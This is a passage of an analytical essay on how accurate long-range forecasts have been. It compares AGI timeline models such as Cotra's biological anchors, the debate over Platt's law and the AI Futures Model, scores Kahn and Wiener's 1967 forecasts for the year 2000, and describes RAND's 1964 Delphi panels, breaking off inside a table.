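Some of the executives' forecasts have already failed. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), published by the AI Forecast Ledger, an unsigned website, had recorded several misses by September 2026, including Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code and the forecast by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Its list is short and favours the most publicised predictions, so its overall score means little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous eighteen months. He suggests that what they expected in six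 months tended to take between six and eighteen.

Under that rule, an executive's predicted date drifts later as the years pass. Suppose he always divides the true remaining time by three and AGI is really coming in 2032. He will say three years in 2023 and two years in 2026, so his predicted date will move from 2026 to 2028, a slope of two thirds. "Two to three years" would describe his forecast throughout that period. By 2029, though, he should be saying one year, and if he still says two or three, dividing by three no longer explains his forecast.

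## Compute-based models and the claim that the answer is always thirty years

Some of the forecasters in the last section calculate their dates with models. Although modellers don't pick these dates directly, critics suspect that they end up at the same comfortable distance as everyone else's. The critics invoke Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, who remarked in the 1980s that forecasts of human-level AI always put it thirty years ahead. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge cited the law in a 1993 speech in which he also predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years".

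The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, applied the thirty-year law to the most influential model of the time. Ajeya Cotra had built the model for Open Philanthropy, and its median date for transformative AI was 2052, 32 years after she released it. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that the numbers were still in flux. Yudkowsky rounded the median to 2050, exactly thirty years away. In his essay, an invented dialogue with a character called OpenPhil, he joked that he had been wondering which adjustable parameters let the model hit thirty so precisely. The dispute also mattered for funding, because Open Philanthropy is a large funder of AI safety work. In December 2025 Yudkowsky was still arguing, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that badly founded timelines had controlled funding.

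### Moravec's forecast of 2010

Yudkowsky's precedent is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a human brain does about 10¹³ (ten trillion) calculations per second. He extrapolated that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and concluded that human-level AI would arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. According to the AI Futures Project, Moravec had already moved his date to 2040 in 1999. His forecast had moved back thirty years in eleven years, a drift slope of 2.7, and his horizon had grown from 22 years to 41.

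Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at that level of knowledge. Moravec could chart only the first. He estimated the calculations needed to run a brain but not those needed to train one, which he had little reason to consider in 1988 because most AI programs had no separate training stage. Yudkowsky expected Cotra's forecast to fail in the same way, because he thought the first AGI would probably use computing power in a manner her comparisons with biology didn't describe.

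### How the biological anchors model works

Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* explains Cotra's calculation. A brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing counts as roughly one calculation. Cotra assumed that engineers would do ten times worse than nature, so her AI needs 10¹⁶ calculations per second to run. She then used trends from past AI systems to estimate how many calculations training a neural network of that size would take. That estimate depends on how long the AI has to work on a task before it learns whether it did well.

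Her other estimates skip the network. One multiplies the brain's speed by the length of a human childhood and adolescence. Another adds up the calculations in every nervous system since animals evolved, on the assumption that all animals are nematode worms. The strangest treats the information in the human genome as the thing an AI developer has to train. Cotra gave each of these "anchors" a weight:

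| Anchor | Calculations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human upbringing | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, Cotra said the model's estimate of the computing power needed spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

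The other half of the model concerns what developers can afford. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ calculations, so 10³³ of them would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that the price of a calculation would halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the required number of calculations every two to three years. The model's forecast is the year in which the largest training budget can pay for the required calculations.

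Forecasters combine these trends into "effective compute", which is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Cotra's long-run rates multiply it by about 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32, or roughly 2.5, each year. If the gap between what developers have and what they need is D orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows by a factor G each year, the gap closes in

D / log₁₀(G) years

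Alexander puts the gap in 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. The table shows how long the gap takes to close at four growth rates. It leaves out spending limits and the spread of Cotra's estimates.

| Growth in effective compute | Factor per year | Years to close the gap | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| Alexander's figure for what Cotra expected | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
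| Cotra's rates, but with algorithms improving threefold a year | 5.6 | 16 | 2036 |
| Growth measured since 2020 | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The growth rate also determines how much the other mistakes matter. If Cotra's estimate of the calculations needed was a thousand times too high, that error makes the forecast date seven and a half years too late at the slowest rate in the table, but three years too late at the fastest.

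### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated how well the law fits. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he pointed out that his own median, which drew on Cotra's model, was forty years away, and that several people he knew had used the same model to reach fifteen years or less. The famous forecasts don't all fit either. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of 2029 was exactly thirty years away, but Moravec's horizon was 22 years.

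Matthew Barnett tested the law on AI Impacts' cleaned-up collection of public predictions. The points look close to the thirty-year line, but a line fitted to them doesn't match it well and implies a forecast more than thirty years ahead in 2020. When Barnett dropped all dates after 2100, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. The result therefore depends on a few very distant dates, as did the slope we calculated from the same collection.

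Karnofsky also defended Moravec. He argued that in 1988 most people would have said human-level AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, as Karnofsky then expected, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 was a much better guide than that view, and forecasters who kept saying "a few decades" for the past few decades were roughly right. This defence weakens as the expected date gets closer. If AGI arrives in 2030, a forecast of "thirty years" was right in 2000 but three times too long in 2020.

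Karnofsky mainly argued that the model gives something like a latest plausible date, because it estimates when one brute-force route to AI becomes affordable and somebody may find a cheaper route first. Yudkowsky doubted that the brute-force route would work at all, and suspected that scaling up the design of GPT-3 would stall not far beyond GPT-3's abilities. But if the route might not work, it's hard to see how he could also call Cotra's date predictably too late. Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character raised this objection, and Yudkowsky conceded that it had some force. He then explained that he thought the biological estimate gave very little information about when AGI will arrive, and that he expected AGI well before 2050 for other reasons.

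### Same date or same horizon

OpenPhil also replies in the dialogue that Cotra's method would have pointed to around 2050 even if someone had applied it earlier. The horizon would then have been sixty years in 1990 and thirty in 2020, and the match with Platt's law would be a coincidence of when she wrote the report.

The formula shows when this is true. Let g be the yearly growth that the model assumes, in orders of magnitude, and r the growth that actually happens. The median date is the current year plus D/g, and D shrinks by r every year, so the drift slope is

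b = 1 − r/g

If effective compute grows as fast as the model assumes, the slope is 0 and the forecast date stays fixed. Platt's law needs a slope of 1, so effective compute would have to stop growing, or forecasters would have to raise their estimate of the compute required as fast as effective compute grew. Something like the second happened between Moravec's forecast and Cotra's. Computers reached the power Moravec predicted on time, but the estimated requirement rose from the compute needed to run a brain to the compute needed to train one.

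The argument works for a fixed formula, but nobody was using this formula in 1990. Karnofsky himself says that he and Cotra would not have made similar estimates then, because too little was known for them to make sense. Putting 1990's computers into a formula from 2020 shows that the formula is consistent, but it doesn't show what a careful forecaster would have said in 1990. Yudkowsky replied that people keep trying this kind of estimate, and that two years before AGI someone will publish another one that puts it thirty years away.

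### The error in algorithmic progress

In February 2026 Alexander revisited the model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thinks Cotra was right on most of the points her critics attacked. AI did improve mainly through more computing power, and no new paradigm replaced deep learning. But he no longer finds a median in the 2050s plausible, and Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022.

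The largest error he found was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%, a threefold gain. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends, also reports a threefold yearly gain from better training techniques and data.

Cotra said that she had spent the least time on this part. She relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown of six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times fewer calculations than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for an AI that nobody has built yet. Her concern was sensible, but she adjusted in the wrong direction.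 Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching a 2012 system was an easy task.

Alexander's 2022 post had already included a sign of this, in a comparison of chess programs by Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra. Modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power, but reaching the 2015 level with 1995 algorithms was practically impossible at any scale. Yudkowsky similarly objected that, at Cotra's rate, researchers should have been able to match GPT-2 with pre-2017 methods and only twice the computing power. He concluded that the whole approach was worthless, but he had made a good objection to this particular number.

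### Was it only one parameter?

Alexander concludes that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. The illustration above partly supports him, because that correction moves the date from 2050 to 2036, and correcting the rest moves it only four more years.

Alexander's other evidence, an update of a later model by Tom Davidson, is weaker. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. He estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them, and his model put full automation of the economy around 2040. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, reran the model with Epoch AI's measurements and got about 2030. Alexander attributes the earlier date to the new growth rates.

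Crox made two changes. The first, using measured growth rates, moved the date only to late 2034 on its own. The second cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³², because Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone gave 2032, and both together gave late 2028. The headline date of 2030 is the average over several scenarios, including one with a serious slowdown. Crox calls the second change the more debatable one, and the 2.5% figure is a rough guess, since the evidence seemed to allow anything from 1% to 10%.

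The settings that Crox lists for Davidson's original model imply that computing power for training would roughly double each year and that algorithms would improve by about a quarter. In fact, computing power grew four- to fivefold and algorithms improved threefold, so the model underestimated both rates by similar factors. Alexander's figures are hard to reconcile with these. He uses 3.6 both for the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and for the measured growth in computing power alone, while Crox puts Davidson's original total at about 2.5.

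Sensitivity tests should have found the weak parameter, but Alexander's 2022 test didn't. He made algorithms improve faster, but he also made hardware improve more slowly, cut the spending limit to a tenth and changed the weights. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he decided that his changes didn't do much. Changing algorithmic progress alone would have told him more. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that the model depended on one or two numbers, though he mostly blamed the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for entering the key growth rates, which were uncertain, as single values. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as Alexander's current median.

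### What is left of Platt's law

Platt's law predicts that the next model will also put AGI thirty years away, but the models after Cotra's didn't. Davidson's date was about 17 years away, Crox's was five, and Epoch AI's own model, GATE, gave 2034. Growth of 10.7 times per year where a modeller assumed 3.6 gives the forecast date a slope of −0.85, so someone who reran the model every January would have moved the date about ten months earlier each time. People who joke about Platt's law expect forecasters to be too early repeatedly, but Cotra was apparently too late. Nobody can be sure of that until AGI arrives, though the assumed growth rates were certainly too low.

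A milder suspicion remains, that modellers stop checking once they reach a respectable answer. Nothing suggests that Cotra aimed for thirty years, and she gave reasons for slowing algorithmic progress. In the illustration, that adjustment added only about six years, so Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted rate would still have put AI 24 years away. But her answer of 2052 was also close to the prevailing view. Alexander was nervous in 2022 that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050 despite their exotic assumptions. He didn't follow it up, partly because the result was so close to what he already believed. More people would probably have checked the inputs closely if the answer had been 2030.

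### When forecasters rebuild the model

Forecast dates also move when modellers change the model, and the AI Futures Model is a well-documented example. It uses a trend in coding ability instead of a comparison with brains. The AI Futures Project extrapolates METR's time horizon for software tasks to the length at which it expects an Automated Coder, then estimates the effective compute needed to reach it. The model allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI speeding up AI research. It also allows time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

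The next stage covers "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and runs until AI matches the best human researcher. After that, the model simulates AI improving itself without human researchers. Many of the parameters are guesses, so the project runs the model many times, drawing each parameter's value from a range.

With each parameter at its median, the models published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 put full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028, and the December 2025 version put it in 2032. A shift of about four years in eight months is a slope of about 6, but the project says that improved modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. Someone testing for drift would see forecasters postponing AGI, although most of the change was a correction to their own earlier work. Rerunning the old model on new data before changing it, as Crox did with Davidson's,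 separates the effect of new evidence from the effect of changes to the model.

Several newspapers made the shift look larger by comparing the year *AI 2027* gave as most likely with the new model's result at median parameters. In a distribution with a long tail of later years, the most likely year comes well before the median, so this comparison would show a delay even if the forecast had not changed. The AI Futures Project adds that a run with median parameters can differ from the median of all the runs. With Lifland's settings, the December model gave 2032 when run with median parameters, while the median of all its runs was late 2030.

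METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model for having 33 parameters and being far too sensitive to the time horizon, and offers an alternative with eight parameters.

The AI Futures Project came to share some of that worry. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August 2026 it therefore added two other ways to estimate the compute required. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If the current uplift is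 only 1.2, the top of a range that METR reported but thought too low, the same calculation gives 33 months and a date in spring 2029. The full model gives earlier dates because AI also speeds up the research that improves it.

The other addition was the revenue of the leading AI company. In December the project had given revenue some weight but kept it out of the model, because nobody knows how much revenue would count as AGI. At the growth rate of the time, 4.1 times per year, revenue of $20 billion would have reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The August version links revenue to AI capability instead of the date, and each forecaster guesses what revenue an Automated Coder would bring.

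This redesign barely changed the dates. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same year for an Automated Coder, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had supplied the guesses for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people would be. The forecasters admitted that they might have unconsciously picked parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose parameters before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen what the simple uplift model gave before he set his. Yudkowsky's complaint about adjustable parameters applies here too, except that the bias would be towards each forecaster's previous date rather than towards thirty years.

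## Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts for the year 2000, scored by field

Most of the forecasts covered so far are for dates still in the future, so we can measure their drift but not yet their accuracy. The hundred forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 all fell due at the end of 2000, and several people have since checked them one by one.

Kahn, a nuclear strategist, worked at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in 1961. In 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a Commission on the Year 2000 and asked Kahn, one of its members, for a set of likely developments that the other members could use as a starting point. He and Wiener, a colleague at Hudson, published their list of innovations in the summer of 1967 in *Toward the Year 2000*, a special issue of the academy's journal *Daedalus*, and again in their book *The Year 2000*.

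### How the Hudson Institute made the list

For their overall forecast, Hudson's staff picked out long-term trends that seemed likely to continue, such as urbanisation and economic growth. They grouped the events of the century into blocks of thirty-three years to see what kinds of change each block had brought. Then they projected figures such as population and national income to 2000. They called the result "surprise-free" because it seemed less surprising than any other single possibility. Kahn and Wiener warned that the real world would almost certainly not be surprise-free.

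Kahn and Wiener compiled the list of innovations much less methodically. They thank four people for useful suggestions, but they describe no panel, vote or calculation, and no item has its own probability or date. They arranged the items in three groups. They thought most people would see the first 25, such as better weather forecasts, as progress. The next 25, including new surveillance techniques and mood-controlling drugs, were controversial. They added the last 50 partly because they found them interesting and partly to show that a list of a hundred near-certain, significant innovations "can be produced fairly easily".

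In the same issue, the commission's chairman, the sociologist Daniel Bell, wrote that no reliable methods of forecasting existed, even for technology. Fred Iklé, another contributor, wrote that without criteria for judging predictions, nobody could tell whether work on the future was making progress. Kahn and Wiener gave no such criteria for their list, so whoever scored it later had to decide what counted as "extensive", "practical" or "relatively effective".

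### Albright's eight judges

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, gave the list to eight judges with backgrounds in various sciences, some from industry and some from universities. Each judge independently rated every forecast on a five-point scale:

| Rating | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bingo | A remarkable prediction that came true |
| 2 | Okay | A good prediction that came true |
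| 3 | Not Yet | It might still happen but hasn't |
| 4 | Oops | Wrong |
| 5 | What? | What were they thinking? |

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as right if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred passed.

Under this rule, a forecast fails if seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", because the average is 2.125, although seven of the eight think it came true. A forecast passes if four say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", because the average is exactly 2. The scale combines whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was, so a true but obvious forecast needs nearly unanimous support, while a striking one can pass despite several "Not Yet" votes.

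Muehlhauser (2016) notes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a study for Open Philanthropy, that averaging ratings of this kind is technically improper, because the steps from "Okay" to "Not Yet" and from "Not Yet" to "Oops" aren't necessarily the same size. He guesses that this doesn't change the overall picture much.

Another scoring of the list suggests that he is right about Albright's total, but that the total depends on how the scorer treats near misses. The futurist Andy Hines graded the hundred items himself, as toughly as he could because he expected a higher score than Albright's. He found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close.

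The share of the hundred that came true was therefore a little under half, or nearly three quarters if Hines's near misses count too.

### The best and worst items

These were the judges' four highest-rated forecasts and four lowest-rated ones, with their numbers on the original list:

| Highest rated | Lowest rated |
|---|---|
| 71. Cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | 35. Human hibernation for months or years |
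| 74. Pervasive business use of computers | 27. Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
| 82. Satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes | 79. Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| 1. Many uses for lasers | 19. Human hibernation for hours or days |

Three of the four best are about computers or communication, and lasers, the fourth, carry much of the world's long-distance traffic.

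The judges agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as the one about satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones. Muehlhauser's example of a vague forecast is "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". One judge could reasonably say that aerobics videos satisfied this, and another that little had changed since 1967.

Twenty-one of the hundred items begin with the word "new", among them new techniques in adult education and new uses of underground tunnels. A forecast like that is nearly bound to come true if read generously. Other items combine several forecasts. Albright's judges had to give a single rating to number 51, which covers permanent crewed satellites, permanent bases on the Moon and interplanetary travel, although by the end of 2000 people had managed only long stays on space stations.

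### Computers and communication against everything else

Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. Bell Labs' summary of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) lists them as infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields.

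Between fifteen and twenty of the hundred forecasts are mainly about computers or communication, depending on how one classifies items like cheap colour copying. If 80% of those came true, they account for 12 to 16 of the 45 successes. That leaves 29 to 33 successes among the other 80 to 85 forecasts, a rate of 36% to 39%.

The economist John Kay noticed the same split when he came across the list in the late 1990s. Kahn and Wiener had foreseen automated management and production, instant banking systems, fax machines and personal pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones". Kay found that very few of their innovations outside electronics had appeared. They had expected personal flying platforms, giant supersonic jets, mining of the ocean floor and artificial moons to light cities at night. Crossing the Atlantic by jet took about six hours in 1969 and still did thirty years later.

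Even in computing, the forecasters did better on what people would do with machines than on the machines themselves. Kay points out that they missed miniaturisation, and that they pictured terminals connected to a large central computer, whereas people got cheap computers of their own. Bell's essay also describes tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices "hooked" into giant central computers. Number 75 on the list is shared computers that homes and businesses pay for by use, much like electricity.

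### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright's explanation is that forecasters in 1967 could already see the technology behind computing and communication becoming more capable and cheaper. He describes the trends as self-sustaining. Better components made more complicated products possible, while cheaper ones let more people afford to try new ideas, and what they learned improved the components again. A forecaster who expected this to continue could predict the home computer without knowing who would invent it, because the parts would eventually be cheap enough for somebody to sell one.

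Forecasters in 1967 had no such trend to extrapolate for human hibernation, because nobody had yet discovered how to make people hibernate.

This explanation is plausible and fits the pattern of hits and misses. But Albright arrived at it after seeing the scores, and only one field in nine stood out, so almost anything special about computing would fit equally well.

A trend visible in 1967 wasn't enough for a reliable forecast. Kay remarks that a forecaster who had extrapolated past progress in transport, new materials, medicines and everyday life would have expected far more than happened. Aircraft had been getting faster for half a century, much as computers were getting cheaper. Aircraft speeds then stopped rising, while computer prices kept falling for the rest of the century. In 1965 Gordon Moore described the growth in the number of components on a chip, now called Moore's Law, but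 he projected it only ten years ahead, to 1975. Looking for sustained trends helps only if we can tell in advance which ones will be sustained.

Albright's loop may be useful to forecasters. Each generation of faster aircraft cost more to develop, so fewer companies could try, whereas cheaper chips let more and more people take part. If that is the real difference, a forecaster should ask whether progress makes the next experiment cheaper or more expensive. Kahn and Wiener's list can't test this idea, because a test would need many technologies with known trends and costs.

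Some forecasts also failed for reasons that have little to do with technical difficulty. American engineers did set off nuclear explosions to dig craters and release natural gas, and then gave up, partly because of the radioactivity. Kay writes that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible but that people didn't want them. The judges were scoring use as well as feasibility for items like these. Computing gadgets had an advantage, because a person could buy one without a treaty or a public inquiry. (Surveys such as Grace and colleagues' ask about feasibility alone, so their dates should avoid this kind of failure.)

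### The items closest to AI

No item on the list describes a machine with human-level general intelligence. The closest is number 76, the widespread use of computers for "intellectual and professional assistance". It lists translation, teaching, literary research, medical diagnosis, traffic control, crime detection, calculation, design and analysis, and ends with computers serving, "to some degree", as a general intellectual collaborator.

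By 2000, engineers designed almost everything on computers, and scholars used them to search texts. The web had free but crude translation programs, and doctors still made diagnoses largely without a computer's help. No computer was useful as a general intellectual collaborator until large language models became good enough, more than twenty years after the deadline. The parts of this item that needed only cheap calculation and storage arrived on time, while those that required a machine to process meaning arrived late.

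The robot forecasts show a similar division. General automation of management and production (28) happened, as Kay says. Number 55 expects extensive use of robots and of machines "slaved" to humans, which was true of car factories in 2000 and hardly anywhere else. Number 25 is automated housekeeping, and the first robot vacuum cleaners went on sale just after the deadline. Kahn and Wiener weren't alone in expecting this. Bell mentions a speech in which Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised housewives a robot maid by 2000, shaped like a box with several arms and one large eye on top.

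So the 80% for computers and communication comes mostly from forecasts about networks, screens and data processing, with very few about anything like intelligence. The section on short-range AI forecasts covers how far this record applies to AGI.

Several of Kahn and Wiener's misses have since come true or nearly so, including effective appetite control (16), which recent weight-loss drugs provide, and battery-powered road transport (10). These forecasts were two decades early, but a score for the year 2000 treats them the same way as months-long human hibernation, which still doesn't exist. If Kahn and Wiener had updated the list every ten years, their dates for the late successes would have receded before the forecasts came true.

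### How confident were Kahn and Wiener?

Whether a hit rate of 45% is good depends on how likely Kahn and Wiener thought the innovations were. They listed them under a heading that described them as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". They wrote that for each item "a responsible opinion can be found" that gives it a great likelihood of arriving before 2000, usually long before, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

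Muehlhauser thinks this means they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true, and that they were therefore hugely overconfident. He compares them with ordinary people answering general knowledge questions of medium or greater difficulty. When such people say they are 90% sure, they are right about 70 to 80% of the time.

He also considers a weaker reading, that Kahn and Wiener may have meant that 90–95% of the items had a great likelihood, meaning anything from 65% to 90%. On that reading they expected roughly 60 to 90 successes, depending on the probability chosen and on how they rated the few items they disagreed with. They would still have been overconfident, though less grossly.

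He prefers the stronger reading because of the book's second table, which lists 25 possibilities that Kahn and Wiener call "substantially less likely" and describe as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything in the second table is less likely than everything in the first, each of the hundred forecasts in the first must have a probability above 83%.

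I'm not sure this last step works. People who sort things into "very likely" and "less likely" usually leave some overlap, and an item with a 75% chance could have ended up in either table. The *Daedalus* version supports Muehlhauser more directly, since it says that innovation "will almost certainly occur" in these hundred areas. But that sentence is about areas, and some innovation in weather control by 2000 was a safe bet even though actual control of the weather, which is how the item reads, was not.

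Kahn and Wiener also said that their book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, and that studies looking more than five or ten years ahead were usually very uncertain. Muehlhauser takes these disclaimers to cover the book's broad scenarios of world politics, not its specific statements about technology. That seems fair, because calling an innovation "very likely" by 2000 is a prediction.

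The Brier score puts numbers on the two readings. For each forecast we take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Suppose Kahn and Wiener gave every item 92.5%, the middle of their range. The 45 successes each cost 0.075², or about 0.006, and the 55 failures each cost 0.925², or about 0.856:

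0.45 × 0.006 + 0.55 × 0.856 ≈ 0.47

Somebody who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

| Probability given to every item | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 92.5% (Muehlhauser's preferred reading) | 0.47 |
| 90% (weaker reading, top of the range) | 0.45 |
| 77.5% (weaker reading, middle) | 0.35 |
| 65% (weaker reading, bottom) | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

Kahn and Wiener score worse than a coin toss on every reading, but how much worse depends heavily on which reading is right. They also never gave each item its own probability. If they privately thought business computers were certain and long hibernation had a 65% chance, their real score would be better than the table shows.

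If every forecast is given a 92.5% probability, the computing forecasts score about 0.18 and the rest about 0.53. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident even in computing, their best field, where about a fifth of the forecasts failed when fewer than a tenth should have. A forecaster who knew the success rates in advance, and gave 80% to computing items and 38% to everything else, would have scored about 0.22, only a little better than saying 50% throughout. Most of Kahn and Wiener's error came from overconfidence, and knowing which field was predictable would have removed only a small part of it.

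Some of the overconfidence may come from their looking for a responsible opinion that an invention was very likely. If ten competent engineers give honest estimates of an invention's probability that range from 20% to 85%, someone looking for such an opinion will find one, even though the group on average has doubts. Doing this a hundred times produces a list of what the most hopeful expert on each subject believed. The collections of public AI predictions had a similar bias, because people who expected AI soon had more reason to say so.

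### What informed people expected in 1967

The hit rate and Brier score cannot show whether Kahn and Wiener knew more than anyone else because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody at the time polled other experts on the same hundred innovations. If informed people in 1967 would have given the average item a 20% chance, the list's 45% hit rate shows real insight, even if Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. If informed people would have said 60%, the list did worse than common opinion.

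Press coverage is only weak evidence of which forecasts seemed surprising at the time. In August 1967 a *New York Times* report, reprinted in the New Zealand Press Association's *Year 2000*, picked out four of the hundred innovations: a pocket telephone, home computers, programmed dreams and artificial moons. The article lists all four in one sentence and doesn't suggest that some were more plausible than others. By 2000 the first two were ordinary and the other two didn't exist.

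The list also doesn't show which innovations Kahn and Wiener considered and left out. A forecaster can get a perfect score by listing a hundred safe predictions, even if the list misses the most important invention of the period. Muehlhauser later searched for other systematic evaluations of old long-range forecasts and reported in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that he found only a few. He concluded that all of them, including Albright's, shared many of the same limitations.

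## RAND's 1964 expert panels

In 1964, RAND asked 82 people to estimate dates for well over a hundred developments, one by one. Theodore Gordon, an engineer and RAND consultant, and Olaf Helmer, a RAND staff mathematician, ran the exercise. Three years later, Kahn and Wiener gave their hundred innovations a single deadline and didn't ask other experts when to expect each one.

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor, who had invented holography.

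### How a date took shape

Helmer and his colleagues had developed the Delphi method to avoid the faults of committees. Gordon's later guide, *The Delphi Method*, explains that in a meeting the loudest person can prevail over someone with a better argument, and that people don't like to abandon an opinion in front of their peers. Delphi panellists never meet. They answer questionnaires separately, and between rounds the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons.

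The science panel began by listing inventions that its members thought the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second round, panellists spread their probability for each item over a series of periods. Gordon and Helmer used these probabilities to calculate each person's median arrival date, then reported the median of those dates across the panel and the two quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. The quartiles therefore show how far the experts disagreed, not how unsure each of them was.

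Gordon and Helmer thought the panel already agreed well enough on ten items. In the third round they announced that consensus and invited objections. They picked 17 of the other 39 items for more work and asked panellists whose dates fell outside the main range to explain why. In the fourth round, panellists saw the majority's date beside the minority's reasons and gave their final answers. The rounds came about two months apart.

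Here is how two of the science panel's dates changed, with the quartiles in brackets:

| | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The median date for personality drugs moved 67 years earlier in about four months. Panellists had read each other's arguments, but Gordon and Helmer had also reworded the item in each round, and the later versions covered only non-narcotic drugs. The membership also changed, since nearly half of the people who served on the science panel answered only one of the four questionnaires. Gordon and Helmer admit they can't say which of these factors moved the medians.

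### Twelve forecasts and what happened

The table gives a dozen final forecasts. Gordon and Helmer printed their charts in order of median date, so an item without a printed date must fall between its dated neighbours. The table dates the Moon landing and machine translation this way.

| Forecast | Median date (quartiles) | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 (1967–1970) | 1969 | 1 year too early |
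| People land on the Moon and return | Between 1968 and 1970 | 1969 | At most 1 year |
| Simple, cheap and effective birth control | 1970 (1970–1983) | Pill on sale from 1960, common by 1970 | About 0 |
| Machine translation with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 | About 2016 | About 40 years too early |
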